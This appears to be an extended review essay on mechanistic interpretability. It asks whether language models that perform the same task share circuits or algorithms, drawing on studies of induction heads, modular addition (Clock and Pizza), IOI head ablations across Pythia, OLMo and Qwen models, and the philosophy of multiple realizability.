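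But searches can produce different circuits even without the overlap penalty or an optimized mask. Twenty searches that differed only in their random starting points shared 20 edges out of 6,560 combined. ACDC, an older method that removes edges one at a time, gave different circuits depending on the arbitrary order in which it visited the heads of a layer. Another method gave different circuits when the researchers changed the names in the prompts.

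I would treat an optimized subgraph as evidence that the model's parts can do the task in that arrangement, and look for further evidence that they do so in normal use.

 

Running the same search on an untrained network would be a useful control, because it would show how much of the apparent ability comes from the search.

### Different circuits that do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret low overlap in almost the opposite way, although Jingcheng Niu co-wrote both papers. They studied a copying task in which each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target, a typical job for induction heads. The rule is the same whatever the words are, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four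 frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them.

Applying ACDC to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times in each of five conditions, gave 75 circuits. Depending on the model, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared 37 to 76% of their combined edges, while circuits from fresh samples of the same band shared 39 to 80%. Most of the difference between bands therefore came from repeating the extraction, so it doesn't show that a model handles rare and common words by partly different mechanisms.

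To find out whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers tested how well circuits transferred between conditions within each model. They began with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions, and added the edges specific to one condition. They then computed

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

Transfer efficiency is near 1 when the added edges help equally in all conditions, and near 0 when they help only in the condition where the researchers found them. In the largest model, the edges raised accuracy by 0.756 in that condition and 0.733 in the others, for a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The lowest value was 0.81, in the smallest model, which does the task poorly.

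How much of the circuit appears to be shared depends heavily on how the core is defined. A core of edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. A core of edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundancy probably explains the difference. If two paths do the same job, ACDC might keep one in three conditions and the other in two. Every circuit would then contain one of the paths, but neither path would be in the core common to all five. Requiring an edge to appear in every condition therefore underestimates what the circuits have in common, especially in larger models.

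How complete the core looks also depends on whether it is treated as a set of connections or a set of components. The figures above come from keeping only the selected connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Under that rule, the strict core's accuracy in the largest model rises by 0.85, to nearly the full score.

The researchers also ran a test that didn't depend on extracted circuits. They replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with the residual stream from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band, to within 0.004.

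To check that these tests can detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran their usual analysis on these six models.

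| | Word-frequency bands in Pythia | Two rules in small transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits for the same condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between circuits for different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.81 to 0.97 | −0.06 |

Transfer efficiency clearly separates the two cases, while overlap doesn't. In the largest Pythia model, two circuits that work interchangeably overlap by only about 0.37, which could easily be mistaken for a difference in mechanism if overlap were the only measure. The control was easy, however, because one rule relied on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The test might not distinguish two mechanisms that use the same edges at different positions in the text, because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions at once.

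Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits extracted from rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, the pattern mostly reversed, though transfer efficiency was still 0.94 to 0.99.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test optimized masks like those of Chen and colleagues, so they haven't shown that those subgraphs also amount to one mechanism. They consider their evidence good that many subgraphs can account for a behavior, but inconclusive about whether the model itself contains several independent pathways. Researchers could test for independent pathways by ablating several circuits together.

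Within a single model, checking whether a circuit transfers between conditions is a good test of whether the mechanism is the same in both, but an evaluator can't directly apply a list of edges from GPT-2 to Pythia. Even patching activations from one model into another requires a translation between their activation spaces. Evaluators comparing models therefore need a description of the mechanism that doesn't refer to particular edges.

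### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction offers such a description. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, that is, as sets of variables with rules for computing each variable from others. The network implements the algorithm if there is a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

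τ(network after intervention *i*) = algorithm after intervention ω(*i*)

for every intervention that ω covers. It isn't enough for the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs. They also have to agree about what would happen if someone changed a step in the middle.

One of their examples is an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two inputs are equal and whether the last two are equal, then outputs "true" if both checks gave the same result. A small network implements the first check with two hidden units. One computes the first input minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. The two units have equal values exactly when the two inputs are equal, so τ translates "these units are equal" into "the first check is true".

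When the network runs on 1, 1, 0, 0, both checks come out true, so the output is "true". We then overwrite the two hidden units with their values from a run that began 1, 0. In the algorithm, this corresponds to changing the first check to false, which changes the output to "false". The network's output has to change in the same way, and here it does. Activation patching and the residual-stream swap in the copying study are both interventions of this kind.

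By this criterion, two networks share a mechanism if the same algorithm is an abstraction of both. For IOI, the algorithm might have one variable for the repeated name and another for the remaining name. In each model, researchers would find the activations that correspond to each variable, patch them, and check whether the model responds as the algorithm predicts. It wouldn't matter which heads carried the information or how many there were.

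Whether two models contain the same mechanism depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. "Read the sentence and output the right name" describes any network that does the task, so at that level having the same mechanism just means having the same behavior. A description that specifies every neuron would fit almost no network except the original. Between these extremes, two models can share an algorithm at one level of detail and differ at a more detailed level. Researchers' disagreement about networks that learn modular addition is partly about this.

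Whether two models count as sharing a mechanism also depends on which translations are allowed. A sufficiently complicated translation could do the computation itself, and researchers would then wrongly attribute that computation to the network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, any network counts as implementing any algorithm if every translation is allowed. Geiger and colleagues similarly warn that loose rules for translation would permit too many claims about what a system represents. A claim that two models share an algorithm is therefore informative only if the researchers restrict the translation, for instance to linear maps.

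### Comparing models without interpreting them

Causal abstraction has the practical drawback that someone must first propose an algorithm. Sun and Toneva developed a method called Congruity to test whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it. Their principle is that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the method samples some of them and asks whether their representations give away which model they came from. It works as follows:

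1. Identify the components that each model does not need for the task. Altering these should leave the algorithm unchanged, so each alteration produces a new implementation of it.
2. Generate two such variants of model A and two of model B.
3. Run the variants on the same inputs and measure the distance between their representations. The distance is small if a linear map can accurately predict each variant's representations from the other's.
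4. Take one variant of A. If it is at least as close to the other variant of A as to a variant of B, add 1 to a running total *s*. Then do the same starting from a variant of B.
5. After *n* rounds, compute the congruity, 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

Each round adds 0, 1 or 2 to the total *s*. If the two models implement the same algorithm, a variant of A should be closer to its sibling about half the time, so the expected total after *n* rounds is *n* and the congruity is close to 1. If every variant is closer to its sibling, *s* is 2*n* and the congruity is 0. For example, a total of 11 after ten rounds gives 1 − |1.1 − 1| = 0.9, and a total of 19 gives 0.1.

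Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on a task with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and they wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and then check the result, for instance by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. For each algorithm, they produced 100 transformers with different sizes and parameters. All were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone could not distinguish the algorithms.

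Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and low between networks with different ones. It also reflected broader similarities, averaging 0.43 among the sorting algorithms as a group and 0.01 between them and the other two algorithms. This suggests that the method can measure degrees of similarity, but it also makes intermediate scores hard to interpret. When the researchers compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech, they got 0.48, about as high as the average for the sorting algorithms.

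The researchers then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification (IOI), using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. The Pythia models ranged up to 2.8 billion parameters, so a difference in size evidently doesn't prevent a high score.

Sun and Toneva take this to agree with earlier circuit analyses, which they cite as showing that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit and the Pythia models another. Tigges and colleagues, whom they cite, found a less clear-cut difference. One kind of head had opposite effects in Pythia and GPT-2 small, but they traced Pythia's answers through much the same steps. The two families may have different circuits and still share most of an algorithm, in which case a low score isn't obviously correct.

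Another difficulty is that the families differ in training data and architecture as well as in any algorithm they use. In the calibration, the variants of an algorithm were separate networks with different designs. In the IOI test, the variants were altered copies of a single trained model, which might resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the task. The high scores within families show that separate training alone doesn't produce a low score, but models in a family also share their data and much of their design. A more decisive test would use models from different families known to share an algorithm, or models from one family known to use different algorithms.

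The method does have some theoretical support. Sun and Toneva prove that the distance ε between two algorithms, measured by how far apart their sets of implementations are, satisfies

ε ≥ (*d* − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (*L* + 1)

Here *d* is the distance between the two models' representations, and δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each model's representations depart from a linear relationship with its output. Δ bounds the difference between the two models' outputs, and *L* measures how much a small change in a circuit can change the representations. If the representations are far apart and the other terms are small, the algorithms must differ. But when one model does the task much better than the other, as is often the case in comparisons of capability, Δ is large and the bound guarantees little.

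Congruity also requires a choice of level. Sun and Toneva state that the level at which it compares algorithms depends entirely on the interventions used to generate the variants. If researchers alter only a few unneeded heads, the variants will all be much like the original model, and another model has to be very similar to it to pass as one of them. More varied alterations would make the comparison coarser.

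### Models that match in some respects

Mechanisms can also match in ways that have little to do with their algorithms. Trott proposes five respects in which a finding might carry over from one model to another: what a component does, when it develops during training, where it sits in the network, how it interacts with other components, and which region of weight or activation space it occupies. A mechanism can match in only some of these respects. Induction heads match in several, since they perform the same function in many models, appear at similar points in training, work with previous-token heads, and tend to sit at similar relative depths.

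Trott tested two of these respects on heads that attend to the previous token. He used nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size had identical training data but different random starting points. At 16 points in training, he calculated the average share of attention each head gave to the previous token. In nearly every run, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve relating training time to the strongest such head explained 95% of the variation across all the models. The position of the heads varied much more, both between runs and between sizes. These measurements show where heads attend, which is necessary but not sufficient for showing what they do.

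Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found a similar split in two larger models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. He studied 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as the `for` loop, which repeats a block of code. For each concept, he wrote prompts that used it in many ways and recorded which MLP neurons were active on every prompt. He then removed the neurons that were also active when the keyword appeared without its usual role, such as the word "for" in a comment. The share of neurons left, which he calls the concept fraction, measures how much of the circuitry responds to the concept and not just to the word.

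Largely the same concepts had the most dedicated circuitry in both models. The rank correlation between the models' concept fractions was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But for both programming languages, the concept fraction peaked at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Growth across layers also differed. For a group of simple Python keywords such as `import` and `break`, Qwen's circuits were already large at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's were almost empty until about layer 10 and then grew steadily.

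Wilam concludes that universality holds for which concepts receive circuitry, but not for where and how the model organizes it. Comparing only two models can't show whether the differences come from architecture, data or chance. The agreement also doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because two models could devote similar shares of their neurons to `for` loops and still process them by different algorithms. Wilam finds that the share of neurons devoted to a concept depends strongly on how ambiguous its keyword is, and both models process the same keywords, so some of the agreement may come from the programming languages themselves.

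What an evaluator can carry over from one model to another depends on how the two models match. A list of concepts that have dedicated circuitry in Qwen is a reasonable guide to what to look for in DeepSeek. But an evaluator who took a detector tuned to layer 18 of Qwen and applied it to the same layer of DeepSeek could miss circuitry that peaks about 12 layers earlier, and wrongly report that DeepSeek lacks it.

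## The same skill produced by different algorithms

Researchers can search every layer of a capable model for a particular algorithm and find nothing, because the model may do the task with a different one. Since the 1960s, philosophers have debated whether creatures with very different brains can have the same mental states, a possibility they call multiple realizability. Much of what they said also applies to neural networks that have the same capability but different algorithms.

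### Octopuses, money and jade

Hilary Putnam introduced multiple realizability to the philosophy of mind to argue against the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If hunger is a kind of brain state, every hungry creature's nervous system must be in the same physical and chemical condition. Putnam thought this very unlikely. Octopuses presumably get hungry, but their nervous systems evolved separately from those of mammals and have a very different structure. A single mental state that mammals and octopuses share, with a different physical basis in each, would refute the theory.

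In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to sciences such as economics. Economists generalize about money, which can be coins, strings of shells or signatures on checks. These share nothing of interest to a physicist, so no physical law could replace the economist's generalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a more radical possibility, in which one nervous system produces the same mental state through different physical states at different times. Language models may do something similar, since researchers can find several circuits for one task within a single model.

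Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that multiple realizability limits how far findings generalize. His example was jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose every piece of jade examined so far has been green, but all of them were jadeite. The observations support the claim that jadeite is green, but they give no reason to expect the same of nephrite. Kim thought that pain would be like jade if its physical basis differs between species, so what scientists learn about pain in people would tell them little about pain in octopuses.

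Fodor answered in 1997 that generalizations in the higher-level sciences do hold across very different mechanisms, though he admitted that he didn't know why. For neural networks, there is at least a partial explanation. Training adjusts a network until it answers correctly on the training data, whatever mechanism it ends up using. Two successful networks should therefore agree on inputs that resemble the training data, but they need not agree on other inputs.

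If Putnam and Fodor's argument holds for capabilities, failing to find one particular mechanism is only weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. Kim's argument is a reason to be cautious about equal scores, because two models that add three-digit numbers equally well may differ on ten-digit numbers if they add in different ways.

### Which differences count

Taken too far, Putnam's argument would make every network a different realization, because no two separately trained networks have the same parameters. Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that many physical differences don't make two things different realizations. A red corkscrew and a blue one of the same design remove corks in the same way, as do a steel one and an aluminum one if both are rigid enough. A waiter's corkscrew and one with two wings are a better example of different realizations, because they use different parts to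 remove the cork.

Shapiro thought this put defenders of multiple realizability in a difficult position. Two things that do a job in the same way are not really different realizations, but if they do it in different ways, there may be few interesting generalizations that cover both beyond the fact that they do the job. He and Thomas Polger later developed criteria for telling genuine cases from spurious ones, and in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* they argue that evidence for multiple realizability is harder to find than most philosophers have assumed.

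*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues against looking for a model's goals in its internal states, partly because different systems could realize the same goal in radically different ways. To demonstrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that most goals have too many realizations for anyone to distinguish goals this way, although they acknowledge that the result may be due to the type of classifier they used.

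However, many differences between weights don't affect how a network works. In a network with two linear layers, doubling every weight in one layer and halving every weight in the next leaves all the outputs unchanged. A classifier that reads raw weights has to learn to ignore such differences, and its failure to do so doesn't show that the networks worked in different ways. The result is a good reason not to compare models by their raw weights, but it is weak evidence about how many algorithms the networks had learned.

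### The Clock and the Pizza

Clock arithmetic is a better test case because researchers can write down the candidate algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add the numbers 0 to 58 this way. Some had ordinary attention, while others had attention weights fixed so that each position attended equally to both numbers. Networks of both designs learned to answer every sum correctly.

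In the networks that Zhong and colleagues analyzed most closely, both algorithms begin by placing each number *a* on a circle, at the angle *wa*, with *w* = 2π*k*/59 for some whole number *k*. The Clock algorithm is the familiar method of adding the angles, which requires the network to multiply coordinates, because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Attention makes this multiplication possible. The score for a candidate answer *c* is then

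Clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' places on the circle. The midpoint has the coordinates

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the center, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The circle divides into thin slices around these lines, hence the name. The line's angle is half the angle of the answer, so the network has to double it. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*, and absolute values are easy to compute with ReLU. The result is

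Pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This score differs from the Clock score only in the extra factor at the front. That factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are, even though this distance doesn't affect their sum. An ordinary clock face, with 12 numbers 30° apart, shows the effect. The pairs in this table all add up to 4, since 16 counts as 4 on a clock.

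| Sum | Angles | Clock score for 4 | Clock's lead over the next answer | Pizza score for 4 | Pizza's lead over the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 60° and 60° | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 1 + 3 | 30° and 90° | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 10 + 6 | 300° and 180° | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 11 + 5 | 330° and 150° | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two numbers in the last row are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the center. The midpoint for 0 + 6 is also the center, so the Pizza algorithm cannot distinguish the two sums, even though their answers differ.

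No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of *k*, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network relied mainly on circles with *k* = 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that are 10 apart, the extra factor is only 0.03 on the circle with *k* = 3, but it is 0.93 on the circle with *k* = 17 and 0.13 on the circle with *k* = 44. The network can therefore still find the sum.

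Removing circles exposed this weakness. With only one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers that were particular distances apart. With three circles left, it got 91.4% right, while the network with ordinary attention got every sum right. Removing circles also did not make the ordinary network's accuracy depend on the distance between the numbers. Before any circles were removed, the two networks gave identical answers.

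Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the attention the network could learn, from none to all. Networks tended to use the Pizza when little of the attention was learned and the Clock when more was, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed more learned attention to produce a Clock. Some networks probably used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest included networks that arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The researchers left these networks' algorithms for later work, so even this simple task may have more than two solutions.

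### A disc and a torus

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one general strategy rather than different algorithms. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the first remainder is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

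Each value of *k* that a network uses does something similar but less exact. It raises the scores of a group of candidates that includes the right answer, and only the right answer does well for every *k*. McCracken and colleagues proved that a network needs surprisingly few values. If it picks *m* of them at random and adds up their Clock scores, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δ*m*, with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

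*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where *n* is the number of possible answers. For *n* = 59, δ = 0.1 and an even chance of success, the right side is 3.3, so four values are enough. With 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible answers, seven are enough. The researchers found that the number of values in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*, for both kinds of attention and for networks without attention.

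This regularity is real, and describing only the Clock or only the Pizza would miss it. But the general strategy covers both algorithms only because it leaves out how a network combines the two numbers. That step determines which sums a damaged network gets wrong.

The same group then made a more specific claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, grouped together all the neurons in a network's first MLP layer that use the same *k*, and studied the shape that their activations form over all possible pairs of numbers. They started from the finding that, before ReLU, most of these neurons compute something close to

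cos(*wa* + φ₁) + cos(*wb* + φ₂)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are constants that differ from neuron to neuron. If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, the expression can be rewritten as

(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos φ₁ − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin φ₁

The whole group then depends on the inputs only through the two numbers in parentheses. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the Pizza algorithm, and over all input pairs they fill a disc. If φ₁ and φ₂ vary independently, the group depends on four numbers, the sine and cosine for each input. Each input then has its own circle, and the two circles together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

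The disc contains less information than the torus. The input pairs (11, 5) and (0, 6) are different points on the torus, but adding the clock-face coordinates of the two inputs puts both pairs at the center of the disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four designs across hundreds of trained networks. Two were the transformers from the earlier study, one with fixed attention and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention. One added the codes for the two numbers before processing them, and the other concatenated them, placing them side by side. The network that adds the codes formed a disc, as expected, and the concatenating network formed a torus. Both types of transformer formed a disc, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In that network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons.

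The researchers also recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most, and measured how much these patterns differed between designs. The difference was 0.03 between the two transformers, and between 0.17 and 0.20 between either transformer and the concatenating network. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally in these networks, and that the two kinds of attention are no longer a counterexample to universality.

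The evidence on the first layer is fairly convincing, so the Clock and the Pizza are no longer a good example of two networks with nothing in common. But the two kinds of transformer still differ. One of Zhong and colleagues' original measures tests whether a score responds in the same way to small changes in the codes for *a* and for *b*. It misclassifies some networks, but on this measure the two transformers were 0.78 apart, more than half the distance between the fixed-attention transformer and the concatenating network (1.35). Some neurons in the transformers with learned attention also respond directly to *a* + *b*, as expected under the Clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these networks as a weak extra source of nonlinearity.

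Whether the disc and the torus are one algorithm is partly a matter of definition. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues emphasize that the disc is a projection of the torus, so all four designs use shapes from the same family. By Shapiro's standard the two look different, because the projection discards information that helps with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, which changes how the network reaches the answer. In practice, an evaluator can choose the description that fits the question. The general strategy is the right description for predicting how many values of *k* a network will need, but to predict which sums will fail when part of the network is missing, the evaluator needs to know whether the network forms a disc or a torus, and probably more than that.

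### Different heads for the same task in language models

Researchers can test a small network on every possible sum, but language models take far more varied inputs. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tests whether three language models depend on the same kinds of attention head. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B have conventional designs but different training data. OLMoE 1B-7B has about the same number of active parameters but is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks.

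For each task, Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with an average, and measured the change in accuracy. To test whether other heads mattered as much, Xu also removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, ten times. The results for indirect object identification (IOI) are below, as changes in percentage points. Parentheses show the mean and standard deviation of the ten random draws, where Xu lists them.

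| Model | Accuracy before | Without previous-token heads | Without S-inhibition heads | Without name-mover heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |

The most important type of head was different in each model. Removing it lowered Pythia's performance by 82 points, OLMo's by 32 and OLMoE's by 18. Yet all three models gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts. OLMoE's accuracy is lower because it often ranks some other word above both names.

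The random controls support two of these three results. OLMo's drop of 32 points is 2.7 standard deviations larger than the average effect of removing random heads, and OLMoE's drop of 18 points is 3.4 standard deviations larger. Xu prefers to report ratios, which make OLMoE's result look much stronger than OLMo's (34 times the random effect, compared with 4.8 times), but OLMoE's ratio is high because its average random effect is close to zero. Relying on a single random draw can also mislead. In Xu's first control for OLMo, removing random heads raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the effect of the S-inhibition heads look infinitely specific. Xu lists no ten-draw control for the largest effect, Pythia's drop of 82 points. Previous-token heads help with many tasks, so part of that drop may reflect general damage to the model.

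Xu concludes that the models implement the same capability differently, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The IOI algorithm has several steps, and each type of head carries out one. Two models could follow the same steps and still depend most on different ones, for instance because each has backups for a different step. The table gives some support to this reading. S-inhibition heads matter almost equally in Pythia and OLMo, and Pythia differs in that its previous-token heads matter even more. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. Removing Pythia's name movers alone did no harm, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads put the wrong name ahead. Tigges and colleagues had also traced the algorithm's steps in smaller and larger Pythia models.

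The previous-token heads are harder to explain in this way, since removing them ruined Pythia's performance but improved the other two models'. For OLMoE, the improvement may have little to do with names. Its usual mistake is to predict a word that isn't a name, and removing the heads may have made such words less likely. Even so, Pythia may well have a different way of detecting the repeated name. To find out, researchers could patch the information about which name is repeated and check whether each model responds as the algorithm predicts.

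Where a head attends is also an unreliable guide to what it does. In another of Xu's tasks, a model reads where two people live and must name the city of one of them. Xu removed the five heads in Pythia that attended most selectively to the right city, expecting accuracy to fall, but it rose from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the text, and their output had apparently been interfering with the task.

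Xu also had only one trained copy of each model, so the differences between models could come from chance in training as well as from their designs or data. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of Xu's prompts, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' original study. Something about Xu's prompts or setup must make the task harder for that model, and it may affect the larger models too.

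Xu also tested the models on completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Pythia, OLMoE and OLMo all got 99.6% right. Removing the five heads that attended most to the starting year lowered Pythia's score by 69 points, OLMoE's by 5 and OLMo's by 1, while removing random heads made practically no difference. In OLMo, the lead of correct years over incorrect ones also shrank by 2 points out of 5, so the heads contributed there too. OLMo may use the same method with more backups. Even so, an evaluator who knew only the scores could not have told that Pythia depends so heavily on five heads.

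A large effect can also be weak evidence of what the removed heads do. When the task was to continue a series such as the days of the week, removing five selected heads lowered OLMo's score by 81 points. But all five were in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer lowered the score by 58 points on average. Most of the damage evidently came from disrupting the early processing of the text.

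Xu reports that, across four tasks and three models, no two of the 12 combinations shared both the same most important type of head and a similar effect. This is a demanding standard for similarity, since previous-token heads were the most important type in both OLMo (32 points) and OLMoE (38 points) on the task about cities, which could equally count as a recurring mechanism.

### Comparing numbers in six models

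Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, found a clearer division between model families. They tested four Qwen models, a Llama model and a Gemma model, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions of the form "Is 1923 > 1987?" They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right word, "Yes" or "No", a higher score than the wrong one. Every model got at least 98% right.

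The researchers swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, then patched activations from the original prompt into the swapped one. In all six models, patching at the first digit of each number affected the answer. The Qwen models also had one or two attention heads with a large effect, around the middle of the network or later. When the researchers plotted the model's activations along the two directions in which they varied most, the "Yes" and "No" prompts overlapped before the layer with these heads and formed separate groups after it. Adding the heads' main direction to their output, or subtracting it, shifted the model's answer steadily toward "Yes" or "No".

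In Llama, the two groups had separated by layer 13, before the strongest head in layer 15. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18 and were separate before the strongest head in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues infer that these heads pass on a signal that many other components have already computed. They conclude that similar performance does not imply a shared mechanism.

The difference in timing is good evidence that the models' circuits differ. The claim that the computation is more spread out holds better for Gemma than for Llama. Gemma's three strongest heads had nearly equal effects (0.08, 0.07 and 0.07). In Llama, the strongest head had an effect of 0.23 and the next 0.09, a larger gap than in the largest Qwen model (0.22 and 0.13). The plots show only the two directions with the most variation, so the Qwen models might represent the answer earlier in a less prominent direction.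 Training a classifier on each layer's activations could check this.

The study also does not establish that the algorithms differ. All six models might compare the leading digits first and store the result in different places. Bhardia and colleagues did not trace individual connections in Llama and Gemma, because they had found no small set of heads to trace them to. The result still gives evaluators a reason not to infer that a model lacks a skill because it lacks a particular mechanism. Someone who learned from the Qwen models to look for a head that creates the "greater than" signal would not find one in Llama or Gemma, although both can compare numbers almost perfectly.

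### Two ways of tracking a shuffle

The cases so far leave open whether different algorithms lead to different performance in undamaged models. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies a task where different algorithms can have this effect. A model reads a series of shuffles of a few objects and has to give the order of the objects after each shuffle. Keeping track of a game or the variables in a computer program involves the same kind of bookkeeping, and many such problems can be translated into shuffles of five objects.

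Li and colleagues found that language models across a range of sizes and designs learned one of two algorithms for tracking the shuffles. They found no evidence that the models use the obvious method of applying the shuffles one at a time. The associative algorithm combines neighboring shuffles into larger ones. With eight shuffles, it first works out the effect of each pair, then each group of four, then all eight. The number of steps grows very slowly, so about 10 steps are enough for 1,000 shuffles. This matters because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

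The other algorithm first computes the parity of the whole series of shuffles. Any shuffle can be built up from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The parity of a series is easy to compute because it depends only on how many of the shuffles are odd, not on their order. Five objects can be in 120 orders, and knowing the parity rules out 60 of them. The model then finds the right order among the other 60 by combining neighboring shuffles, much as in the associative algorithm.

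Li and colleagues distinguished the two algorithms partly by training small classifiers, called probes, to read the parity and the order of the objects from the activations at each layer. If a model uses the shortcut, a probe should read the parity perfectly after a fixed number of layers, however long the series is. The order should become readable only gradually, with each layer roughly doubling the length of series for which a probe can read it. They confirmed the difference by patching, since a model that computes parity separately should react differently when the patched shuffle has the opposite parity.

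The two algorithms differed markedly in robustness. Models that took the shortcut seemed to struggle to carry out the second stage reliably, and the algorithm a model used sometimes made a large difference to its accuracy on long series. Which algorithm a model learned depended heavily on chance, but the researchers could push it toward either one by first training it on a task that encouraged or discouraged the use of parity.

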